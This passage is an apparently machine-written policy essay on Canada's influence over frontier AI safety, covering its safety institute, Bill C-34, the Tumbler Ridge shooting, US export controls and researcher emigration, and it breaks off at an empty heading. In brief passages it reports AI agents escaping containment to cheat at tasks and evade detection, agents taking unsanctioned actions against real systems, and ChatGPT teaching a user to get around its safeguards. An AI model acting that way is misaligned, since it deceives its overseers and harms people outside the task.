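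Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter, objected that talk of extinction distracted people from job losses and the misuse of personal data. Kyunghyun Cho, who had worked with Bengio on the 2014 translation paper, believed that generous funding was drawing junior researchers into work on extinction risk. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that supported several groups campaigning on extreme risk, had made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian universities and institutions. Bengio replied that his warnings concerned immediate as well as potential threats, and that he was not affiliated with the groups behind the letters.

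Sutton's complaint was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because researchers no longer have to imagine an AI agent that works against its developers' wishes. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat at tasks and tried to avoid detection. The incidents do not show that AI will cause human extinction, and a critic can accept that they happened and still think ordinary security measures are the right response.

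The complaint that this work distracts from AI's present harms is harder to settle. Money for LawZero could have gone to studying AI in hiring or policing. But half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity, according to a survey that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites in AI for All, so the public does not seem to regard extreme risk as a fringe concern.

### What the work needed from frontier labs

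Most of this research needed very little from the companies that build the leading models.

| Work | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Theory of Scientist AI | Neither internals nor paid access |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Neither |
| International AI Safety Report | Neither, though it relies partly on tests the labs publish |
| *SafeArena* | Paid access, for the commercial models |
| Guardrail for Claude or Gemini (planned) | Paid access, and control over the agent's actions |
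| Activation probes | Internals of an open-weight model |
| Roger Grosse's work on tracing answers to training data | Internals and training data, at Anthropic |

A bank that uses Claude as an agent controls the computers on which Claude acts, so it could have the planned guardrail, Scientist AI, check each action without asking Anthropic for Claude's weights. The guardrail could protect people from an agent running inside Anthropic only if the company agreed to install it.

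Grosse's research is the only work in the table that required access to a frontier lab's internals, and he did it at the lab. Researchers who want to do more such work have to choose whether to work at a frontier lab. In October 2026, Bengio urged frontier-lab employees who put safety first to leave, in an open letter in the newsletter Transformer addressed partly to researchers he had trained. A researcher who followed that advice and joined LawZero would bring valuable experience of how the labs train their models, but would lose access to the models' weights.

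## What the Canadian government can require of AI models built abroad

Bengio could use his open letter to ask people to leave the frontier labs, but he couldn't make the labs do anything. A lab may adopt a Canadian method because it works, or heed a Canadian warning because the evidence is good, but this influence by knowledge leaves the lab free to ignore both. A government can also use influence by authority, ordering a company to act and punishing it for refusing.

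To enforce requirements on ChatGPT or Claude, Canada needs a law that covers the company that provides it, a way to detect violations, and a penalty larger than the cost of complying. Canada can attach conditions to a service sold in Toronto even though it cannot regulate a training run in California.

A lab that disliked a Canadian safety rule could also withhold its model from Canada. Meta did something similar after Parliament passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers. It blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Withholding the model would not fully protect Canadians, because an AI agent running abroad could still break into a Canadian hospital's computers.

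### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has no legal power to demand a model from a company or delay a release. The institute, which opened in November 2024, is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, and its original C$50 million covers five years. Its work includes the university grants described earlier and government-chosen projects carried out by the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation.

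AI for All adds C$50 million to study emerging risks and evaluate AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. If the government spreads the new money over the strategy's five years, the institute will have about C$20 million a year while the two budgets overlap. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, or about C$120 million, six times as much.

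The Prime Minister's launch announcement gives no staff numbers for the Canadian institute. If half of the C$20 million went to testing models, it could pay for 30 specialists at C$200,000 each and about 80 rented chips at the price used earlier. A team of that size could do useful work on open-weight models, but it would need the developers' cooperation to test the best closed models.

Britain has had that cooperation for longer. In late 2024 its institute and the American one tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. The Canadian institute's best-known tests, joint exercises with other countries' institutes in 2025, used models that were already available. They examined how well the models' safeguards held up in different languages and how safely AI agents behaved.

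The Canadian institute probably does not see frontier models regularly before release. Canada's Prime Minister promised "transparent evaluations of AI models" in June 2026 but did not mention unreleased ones. In October, Canada and Britain renewed their AI security partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes Canada's contribution as research and Britain's as testing and evaluation. The two governments agreed to exchange information regularly on frontier models' abilities and risks, but committed only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

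Britain's institute cannot compel companies to hand over their models either. Companies probably cooperate because they want to know about the problems its testers find, and because refusing would look bad. The Canadian institute could therefore improve its access without a new law if it had more money and spent it on hiring testers the labs respect.

The Canadian government's access to Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 also depended on Anthropic's choice, and Washington soon interrupted it.

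### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada nearly had a general AI law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill, C-27. It covered "high-impact" AI systems, and the companies responsible for them would have had to:

- assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results
- monitor whether those measures worked, and keep records
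- publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to

The minister could have ordered an audit or told a company to stop using a dangerous system. Breaking these rules could have cost a company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, or up to C$25 million or 5 per cent for the worst offences.

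The original text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed categories of high-impact systems, including those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT. Critics also objected that the minister who promoted the AI industry would regulate it.

Parliament never voted on the final version. C-27 died, along with every other unfinished bill, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, ending the session.

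AI for All does not revive the act's general duties. The laws named in the launch announcement cover privacy and online safety. The strategy also promises work on watermarks for AI-generated content and a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products. Certification may help a hospital choose between two products, but it would give Canada little control over a lab that didn't apply for it.

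Critics complained at once about the plan's lack of detail. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) noted that the plan set numerical targets for jobs and AI use but said little about how it would protect Canadians from harm. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The criticism was fair on the day of the launch, but six days later the government introduced a bill that filled in part of the plan.

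### Bill C-34

The Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would create a separate legal category for AI chatbots, though it has drawn most attention for its proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains some of the provisions that the law firm calls the bill's most novel.

If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available at that moment. Operators would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots pose as people or licensed professionals, encourage violence, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from others.

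Each company would have to publish a digital safety plan that assesses the risks of its service and the effect of its safeguards. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could summon witnesses, order changes and give accredited researchers access to companies' data. This access could help Canadian universities study how chatbots affect people, though it is unlikely to include model weights.

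The commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. At the ALL IN conference in Montreal in September, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of "billions of dollars in fines", as BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026) reports. A company would need revenue of about C$33 billion for a single violation to cost it C$1 billion. Google's parent company had revenue of about US$400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine for one violation would be about US$12 billion. A startup with little revenue would face at most C$10 million per violation.

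These are substantial powers over how a chatbot talks to people, but they do much less about the dangers that most frontier safety researchers study. None of the duties DLA Piper describes would require a lab to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to delay the release if it could. An agent that breaks into computers during a long task may not be conversing with anyone, so a rule about conversations might not cover it.

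Future regulations could extend the list of harmful behaviours and will decide which services are large enough for the law to cover. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. One MP defended this by saying that a bill settling everything would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist finds implausible. Some flexibility is defensible, because a statute that described the chatbots of 2026 in detail would soon be out of date. But for now a lab cannot tell exactly what Canada would require of it.

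Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada made a similar point more gently, saying in rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia wants Ottawa to go further on chatbots that flatter their users.

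As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator* that officials expected the regulator to take 18 months to set up, and that Marc Miller, the minister in charge of the bill, would not give a date. If the bill passed in March 2027 and the 18 months began then, the regulator would open in September 2028.

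### What binds an American lab today

Until then, American labs in Canada are subject to older laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

| Rule | What it requires of a US lab | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy law | Lawful handling of Canadians' personal information | In force, but the regulator cannot impose fines |
| Quebec privacy law | The same, plus notice of fully automated decisions | In force, with fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
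| Copyright law | No unlawful copying of protected work | In force; authors and publishers are suing |
| Bill C-34 | Crisis measures and public safety plans for chatbots | Before a committee |
| Data-centre principles | Responsible use of power and water | Voluntary |
| Paris Call | Some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns | Voluntary |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Risk controls for high-impact systems | Dead since January 2025 |

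Ordinary criminal and civil law also applies. A Canadian harmed by a chatbot can sue its maker, but the courts would act only after the harm. None of the binding rules in the table requires a company to show that a new model is safe before Canadians can use it.

Federal privacy law is another example of a rule that achieves little without a strong penalty. Canada's privacy commissioner found that X, Elon Musk's social network, had violated the law in a case involving sexual deepfakes made with Grok. The commissioner can investigate and recommend changes, but has to go to court to get a binding order. Ottawa's planned regulator would be able to issue such orders itself.

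### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged violent content, but had not told the police. When this became public, Solomon called the company's representatives to Ottawa. OpenAI then said it would loosen its criteria for referring cases to the police and set up a direct contact with the RCMP, the federal police force.

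OpenAI changed its policy within weeks under pressure, although no Canadian law required it to. The company wanted to keep its Canadian customers and avoid a harsher law, and a minister could draw attention to its failure. Such pressure can work faster than legislation, but it depends on public anger, and OpenAI could reverse the policy later.

The government also had to rely on the company for information. In September, seven months after the shooting, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published details of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press reported on 25 September that Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, had not known the extent of those conversations before the article appeared.

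Vennavally-Rao (2026) writes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the reporter had learned ChatGPT taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. The reporter was still trying to get answers from OpenAI. A regulator with the power to summon witnesses and obtain records could have asked for the conversations in February.

British Columbia instead sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The court will have to weigh whether the police would have acted on such a call. A California judgment is easier to enforce against a Californian company, but suing there leaves an American court to decide what OpenAI owed to people in a Canadian town.

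DLA Piper thinks the crisis rule in Bill C-34 is almost certainly a response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. As the firm describes it, the rule would send the user to a crisis service but would not require a call to the police, even though the lack of such a call is the failure Strickland (2026) describes in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. A crisis worker might warn the police, but someone planning an attack could close the chat instead of contacting the service.

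After the *Mother Jones* report, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

### Data centres and copyright

The labs need electricity and land for their data centres, and Canada has plenty of both. That could give Canadian governments more leverage than the country's consumers do, because a company can withdraw a chatbot overnight but cannot move a data centre. Meta plans to build Canada's largest data centre in Alberta, and Anthropic plans its first Canadian one in Nova Scotia.

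Ottawa has not yet used this leverage to make AI models safer. In September 2026, 23 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to a federal framework for building data centres. They promised to limit water use, to be open about local effects, to provide lasting local benefits and "strategic value to Canada", and not to shift electricity costs to the public. BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada's new data centre framework* (2026) found no clear definitions or penalties in the framework.

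The promises cover the data centres and their neighbours, but not how the models inside behave. Ottawa could ask for more, such as access for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in return for federal support. But the provinces control most decisions about electricity and land, which weakens Ottawa's position. Solomon said that provincial regulators could make rules for data centres with "more legislative teeth". Provinces also compete for these projects, so one that demanded safety tests could lose the investment to another.

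Anthropic listed four Canadian copyright actions as a risk in the document it filed in October 2026 before offering its shares to the public, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic IPO filing lists a Canada-based risk* (2026). Authors and news publishers accuse the company of illegally copying their work to train its models. Anthropic denies wrongdoing. It has already paid US$1.5 billion to settle a similar case in the United States.

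It makes sense that copyright appears before safety law on such a list, because Canadian copyright law is in force and a court can award damages under it. A ruling against Anthropic could also affect which texts a lab may use for training, which no Canadian safety rule covers. But the authors and publishers want control over their work and payment for it, and winning would not make the models safer.

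### The American export controls of June 2026

The US government has more power than the Canadian government over which AI models Canadians can use. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). It restored access on 1 July.

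Canadian users therefore lost both models for 19 days, along with everyone else. An exemption for Canadians might not have helped, because Anthropic would still have had to check every user's nationality. The Canadian government, which had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview only days earlier, was in the same position as any other foreign customer.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in late June, but at the American government's request it limited the release to some users in the United States. Canadians, like most Americans, had to wait until OpenAI opened it to the public on 9 July. The delay was short, but a safety researcher in Toronto who wanted to examine the model during those two weeks could not have bought access to it.

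*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the national security law publication Lawfare, argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in practice. An executive order of June 2026 calls for voluntary arrangements that would let the American government see leading models up to 30 days before release. Canada has no similar arrangement, so it depends on what the companies or the American government choose to share.

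American trade policy could also discourage Canada from enforcing its own rules. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A fine of several billion dollars on an American lab could provoke a similar response. The new commission's independence would help it resist that pressure, but Parliament could still give in and change the law.

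The June order did not cover Cohere's models, so a hospital running one on its own machines could have kept using it. That is a good argument for having a Canadian developer. But Cohere's models are much weaker than the ones Anthropic withdrew, and the company depends on American chips, which exposes it to a different kind of export control.

### Working with other governments

Canada's main reason to seek common rules with Britain and the European Union is that a lab could give up the Canadian market fairly easily, but would find it much harder to give up all three markets.

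On 18 September 2026, Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety, and three days later Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Solomon then said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). He has described Canada's role as "advocating alongside our partners" (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026).

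The United States is a member of the G7. Its support could give an organisation real power over the labs, but the US government could weaken the organisation's rules before agreeing to them. The organisation could move faster without American support, but it would have no authority in the country where the leading models are built.

Canada has also belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes since its launch in November 2024. Members compare methods and run joint tests, including the 2025 exercises, so a small institute doesn't have to invent every test itself. A shared method is also harder for a company to dismiss than one country's own, though the network cannot give orders to companies.

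The stated aims of the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada launched with Germany in February 2026, are mainly commercial. The Prime Minister's announcement says the alliance will attract foreign investment, promote Canadian talent and open new markets for Canadian companies. Cooperation with Germany has helped safety research, though, through the funding for LawZero.

The same announcement lists 12 partners that have signed agreements or joint statements with Canada since March 2025, including Australia and the United Arab Emirates but not the United States.

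In November 2026, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

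Even so, the signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the two models that led the Intelligence Index in November. The Canadian AI Safety Institute could ask both companies to keep their promise by letting it test their next models before release. If either refused, Canada could complain publicly, but it would have no law to force the company to comply.

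## Does losing researchers mean losing influence over AI safety?

If Canada cannot force OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over a model for testing, its influence depends mostly on what Canadian researchers know and whether the labs listen to them. That makes departures more worrying. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says in AI for All that the country needs people who can build advanced models and evaluate their safety if it wants to shape the future of AI. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

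1. Shaping safety work on frontier models requires access to those models or to the people who build them.
2. Most of the models and most of those people are in American labs.
3. A researcher who joins an American lab no longer adds to Canada's influence.
4. Canada cannot get the access another way.

The conclusion is that each departure reduces Canada's say over the safety of frontier models.

The argument that Canada loses influence when researchers leave conflicts with its own premise that influence requires the access available in American labs. If that premise is true, a researcher in Toronto without access had little influence to begin with, so Canada loses little when she leaves. The conclusion holds only for researchers who already had some influence from Canada, through theory, tests or advice to the government, and if such people exist, access is less necessary than the argument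 assumes.

### What people outside the labs have changed

The access in question must mean more than paying to use Claude, which anyone can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, with the best closed models. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to see the most they could do, so an ordinary customer could not have made the same comparison.

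Testers with this kind of access can find things that matter to a lab. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same month, Britain's institute recorded 19 occasions, across ten test runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar incidents that month. The British testers worked for a government, outside the labs, but they still needed a model to test.

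Researchers can do theoretical work without access to frontier labs, though it can take decades to affect AI safety. Sutton and Barto's work on reinforcement learning is a fair example of outsiders shaping safety work, because labs now use the method to make models behave as people want. But their work gave Alberta no say in how OpenAI used the method. It is too early to know whether LawZero's theory will have a similar effect.

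Public pressure can work much faster. OpenAI changed its rules on calling the police within weeks of the news about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and the change didn't require technical expertise in Ottawa. Warnings about more distant dangers have had less effect. Hinton and Bengio have been giving them since 2023, and governments still disagree about whether the dangers are real.

Some safety work concerns the computers around a model. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the July break-in at Hugging Face on OpenAI's failure to isolate its test environment and to enforce limits on what the models could do there. They point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model, which means a Canadian bank or hospital could do this now.

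Changing how a lab trains its next model or studying the internals of a closed model therefore requires access. Access also helps a great deal with testing, but much of the rest of AI safety work can be done without it.

### Where the models and their builders are

It is roughly true that most of the models and their builders are in American labs. Schwab and colleagues class Canada as an "AI middle power", a place with no frontier developer but some influence as a market or rule-maker. They treat Cohere as a borderline case. It falls short because outside estimates put the compute used for its models below 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply.

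China is the main exception, because some of its labs release their weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated break-in once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models, so it is capable enough to be worth studying for safety. Its 2.8 trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, which would let a group in Montreal study them on a modest grant and without an American company's permission. The findings might not hold for Claude, though, because Anthropic and Moonshot train their models differently.

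### Whether emigrants still help Canada

Canadian-trained people can shape AI safety without Canada itself having influence over it. One test of Canada's influence is whether a lab would have acted differently if a Canadian minister, university or funder had made a different decision.

When Ilya Sutskever helped dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, he probably had more power over a frontier lab than any other Toronto graduate has had, but nobody in Canada had a part in the decision. Jimmy Ba is an even clearer case, because he held a federally funded Canadian chair while in charge of safety at xAI, and that post gave Canada no control over Grok.

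Emigrants might still help less directly, by sending home knowledge, contacts or advice. Economists have measured part of this using patents. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so citations are a rough record of where inventors get their ideas.

Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, studied 793 American patents whose inventors all lived in India. They paired each patent these inventors had cited with a similar uncited patent of the same age. Inventors in India and Indian emigrants were more common among the cited patents than the uncited ones, which suggests that location and ethnic ties made a difference. The table shows how likely an inventor in India was to use an idea from each source, compared with an idea from a foreigner with no Indian connection.

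| Source of the idea | All patents | Top 5% of patents |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Indian emigrant | 1.14 | 2.02 |
| Inventor in India | 1.81 | 1.35 |

Across all patents, inventors get 81 per cent more knowledge from a colleague at home than from a stranger. If the colleague emigrates, that advantage falls to 14 per cent, so the inventors who stay get about 37 per cent less knowledge from her than before.

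For the most-cited patents, emigrants are instead the better source. This is relevant to frontier research, where a few ideas matter far more than the rest. But the figures for the top 5 per cent come from only 38 patents, and the estimated advantage of being in India for that group is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In computing and communications, the field closest to AI, Agrawal and colleagues found no clear effect of either kind. They suggest that Indian software inventors drew on ideas from around the world.

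Ties may be stronger when emigrants once worked in the place they left. The Indian study identified emigrants by surname, so it counted some people who had never lived in India. *Gone but not forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) instead tracked inventors who moved. It found that about 50 per cent more knowledge flowed to an inventor's former location than if the inventor had never lived there, and it credits personal relationships for much of this.

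Canada's influence depends more on its ideas reaching the labs than on the labs' ideas reaching Canada. In *International labor mobility and knowledge flow externalities*, Oettl and Agrawal (2008) measured knowledge flows in both directions. They tracked 2,143 pairs of a company and a foreign country from 1980 to 2000 and checked what happened after an inventor moved from one to the other.

Oettl and Agrawal found that each move raised the new country's citations of the inventor's old employer by about 4 per cent the next year, even after they allowed for citations by the inventor and the new employer. That is about one more citation, on an average of 24 a year. Citations in the other direction rose by about 3 per cent, or roughly half a citation. They warn that the cause could partly run the other way, since companies may recruit from places whose ideas they already use.

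They also found that knowledge flowed back about twice as strongly when the inventor moved abroad but stayed with the same company. If that holds for AI, Google's Montreal office may learn more from a colleague who transfers to California than the Université de Montréal learns from a professor who leaves for OpenAI.

Shvadron and colleagues found that the United States continues to benefit from the work of scientists who earn doctorates there and then emigrate. American companies and institutions account for 70 per cent of patent citations to the work these scientists publish before leaving and 50 per cent of citations to what they publish afterwards. The new country's share rises only from 2 to 10 per cent. The United States also accounts for about half of patent citations to foreign science in general, so it seems to benefit from its emigrants because it has so many companies able to use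 research, wherever it comes from. Canada has far fewer such companies, so it should expect to keep much less of the benefit when its researchers leave.

Emigrants also shift some of their attention to research from their new country. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that scholars who move begin to cite work from their new country slightly more, relative to work from the country they left. A researcher who keeps a Canadian post may not follow this pattern.

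Researchers who keep in touch with colleagues at home may find it easier to return. *Return migration of German-affiliated researchers* (2021) finds that academic fields whose emigrants published more with colleagues in Germany also had higher rates of return (a correlation of 0.45). This doesn't show that collaboration brings people home, because those who already plan to return have good reason to keep up their contacts.

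Most of the stronger evidence on cause and effect comes from poorer countries. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reviews studies in which a change in visa rules or funding worked like an experiment. When an African scientist trained in the United States returned home, colleagues who had never left published 12 per cent more. When the United States offered more visas to Filipino nurses, nine new nurses qualified in the Philippines for each one who left, because the chance of emigrating drew so many students into nursing.

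Something similar could happen in AI. Californian salaries may attract students to AI programs in Toronto who would otherwise have studied something else, and some of them will stay in Canada. But Canada benefits only if its universities can take more students, as the Philippine nursing schools did. It might gain from letting graduates leave freely for American labs and still lose when those labs hire the professors who teach them.

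None of these studies measures influence over safety, and a frontier lab differs from the companies in the patent data. A researcher at Anthropic can't tell a friend in Montreal how the next Claude works if the company wants to keep that secret. Most emigrants probably add less to Canada's influence than they would have at home, but emigrants can still add to it, as Duvenaud did by returning to Toronto with experience of designing sabotage tests at Anthropic. How much they add varies a lot with whether they keep a Canadian post or come back.

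### Whether Canada can get access another way

Testing agreements and laws both give a government access even if it employs no one who has worked at a frontier lab. Canada has some voluntary promises from the labs but no law that requires testing, which is normal. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none outside the European Union required developers to have their models evaluated.

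The EU's example shows that such a law is possible, but not that it would work for Canada. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, that enforcing it against frontier labs is politically risky, and that Washington will not let foreign rules constrain American AI development.

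Even a law that a lab obeys may change little about its model. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules are easier to confine to one market than privacy rules were. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to meet European privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. An AI lab can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for the countries that require them.

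The argument is weaker for rules about the model itself, because training a separate version for each market would be expensive. If Canada required a lab to publish a safety plan, the lab would probably publish one. If Canada required a model to pass a test that the current version fails, the lab would have to fix the model to keep selling it there, and might then sell the improved version everywhere. It could also leave Canada, unless larger markets used the same test.

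Canada could also negotiate with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier labs seek guarantees of continued access, after the American order of June 2026 cut off allied governments without warning. Canada's guarantee could cover early access for the Canadian AI Safety Institute as well as ordinary use. Canada could offer electricity and land in return, but no agreement can fully protect it from a change in American policy.

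Canada can still get access in another way, though it has not secured much so far. The original conclusion is therefore too broad. A departure reduces Canada's influence when the researcher was doing safety work that others cannot easily replace and keeps few ties to Canada, and when Canada has not obtained the access by other means.

### Two thought experiments

If every researcher who left Canada for an American lab returned, but all the compute stayed where it is, Canadian universities would gain hundreds of people, some of whom know how to train the largest models. Cohere and the Canadian AI Safety Institute could also hire them, and the institute would then have testers who knew what to ask a lab for.

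If the researchers returned to Canada, they still couldn't open Claude's weights or delay its release. The labs would lose some very good people but replace most of them. Canada would also lose its informal contacts at the labs, and nobody from Toronto would be present when Anthropic's safety team argued for delaying a release.

Their experience would also become outdated quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a leading training run after three years would cost between 8 and 43 times as much as the last one the returning researchers had worked on. Some of what they knew about running large clusters would no longer apply, although what they knew about designing good tests would stay useful for longer.

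Suppose instead that every AI researcher leaves Canada, but the country has a legal right to test each frontier model before anyone can sell it there. In theory, Canada would have far more influence than it has today, because a lab would have to submit its model for testing or give up the Canadian market.

Someone would still have to carry out the tests. Canada could pay Britain's institute to do it, which might work well, but British testers would then choose what to look for. A lab could also give the testers a version of its model with the safeguards on and let them conclude that the model was harmless. Officials without technical advice might not notice that the model hadn't been tested with its safeguards off.

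They would also have to decide what to do with a bad result. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. If Canada had only the right to test a model, the lab could still release it after a bad result.

The experiments suggest that Canada would gain more influence over AI releases from the right to test models and refuse their release than from a mass return of researchers. But it would need a few dozen skilled people to use that right. The Canadian AI Safety Institute could afford about 30 testing specialists, by the earlier estimate, so losing five to OpenAI would be a serious problem. Most of Canada's thousands of other AI researchers could leave without affecting its ability to test a model.

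### Building a frontier model at home

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada favours keeping a model developer in the country. It argues in *AI for All* that depending on foreign models gives others leverage over Canada, especially in government and defence. A Canadian frontier lab would also be the most direct way to address the problem of access, because its developers would be subject to Canadian law.

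Cost is the obvious objection. The training run estimated earlier at C$1.6 billion would cost between C$13 billion and C$69 billion after three more years of growth at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give. They think all but a handful of states should stop trying to train models at the leaders' pace and instead try to control how they run and use models.

The department could reply that a Canadian developer is worth having even if it never reaches the frontier. It would keep working if Washington cut off access again, and its staff would learn skills that safety testers need. These are good reasons to support Cohere, but weaker reasons to expect influence over AI safety, because the greatest dangers would still come from more capable models built elsewhere.

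### Specialising in safety

The same department also wants safety to be a Canadian speciality. It says LawZero's mission places Canada at the centre of the worldwide effort to keep AI aligned with human interests. Specialising in safety is a much cheaper strategy, and Canada already has the researchers for it.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates in countries like Canada waste their effort seeking leverage over the United States and China that they will never have. He thinks this hurts their credibility at home and makes AI safety look bad in Washington. He wants them to work instead on making the use of AI go well in their own countries, where few people are doing so and progress is possible. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Dean Ball (2026) make the related economic argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting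 frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht's criticism applies better to campaigns for global treaties than to LawZero's research. He recommends making AI safer in use, which is what LawZero's planned guardrail is meant to do, and a bank, for example, could adopt it without the labs' consent. If the guardrail worked, specialising in safety would give Canada influence over how people use frontier models, and perhaps later over how labs build them.

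### Acting through alliances

Leicht doesn't think safe use at home is enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on AI's risks and miss most of its benefits. He wants allied democracies to build such models together. Reed, who conducted the interview, says Leicht estimates this would cost about US$500 billion over four years. If Canada paid a tenth, its share would be about C$17.5 billion a year, nearly nine times the C$2 billion that the federal government has committed to AI compute in total.

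That is a lot of money, but it would give Canada a say in decisions about a frontier model, including when to release it. Canada would have only one vote among several, and its partners might care more about catching up with the Americans than about safety. Ottawa has started much smaller with the Sovereign Technology Alliance, through which Canada and Germany plan to share computing and agree on common tests for AI models.

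An alliance could also include the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership that would get the most advanced chips first and gradually absorb the private labs' frontier projects. Canada might gain a place in the organisation that built the most capable models, but it would also depend more than ever on American goodwill. The paper acknowledges that a single project would further concentrate AI development.

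Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that a country which aligns itself with one AI superpower is betting that the superpower will stay willing to provide access. It advises countries that make this choice to put the terms in a bilateral agreement and keep a way out. Canada, which already relies on American models, would give up little by following this advice and could still work with Germany or Britain.

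### Relying on individuals

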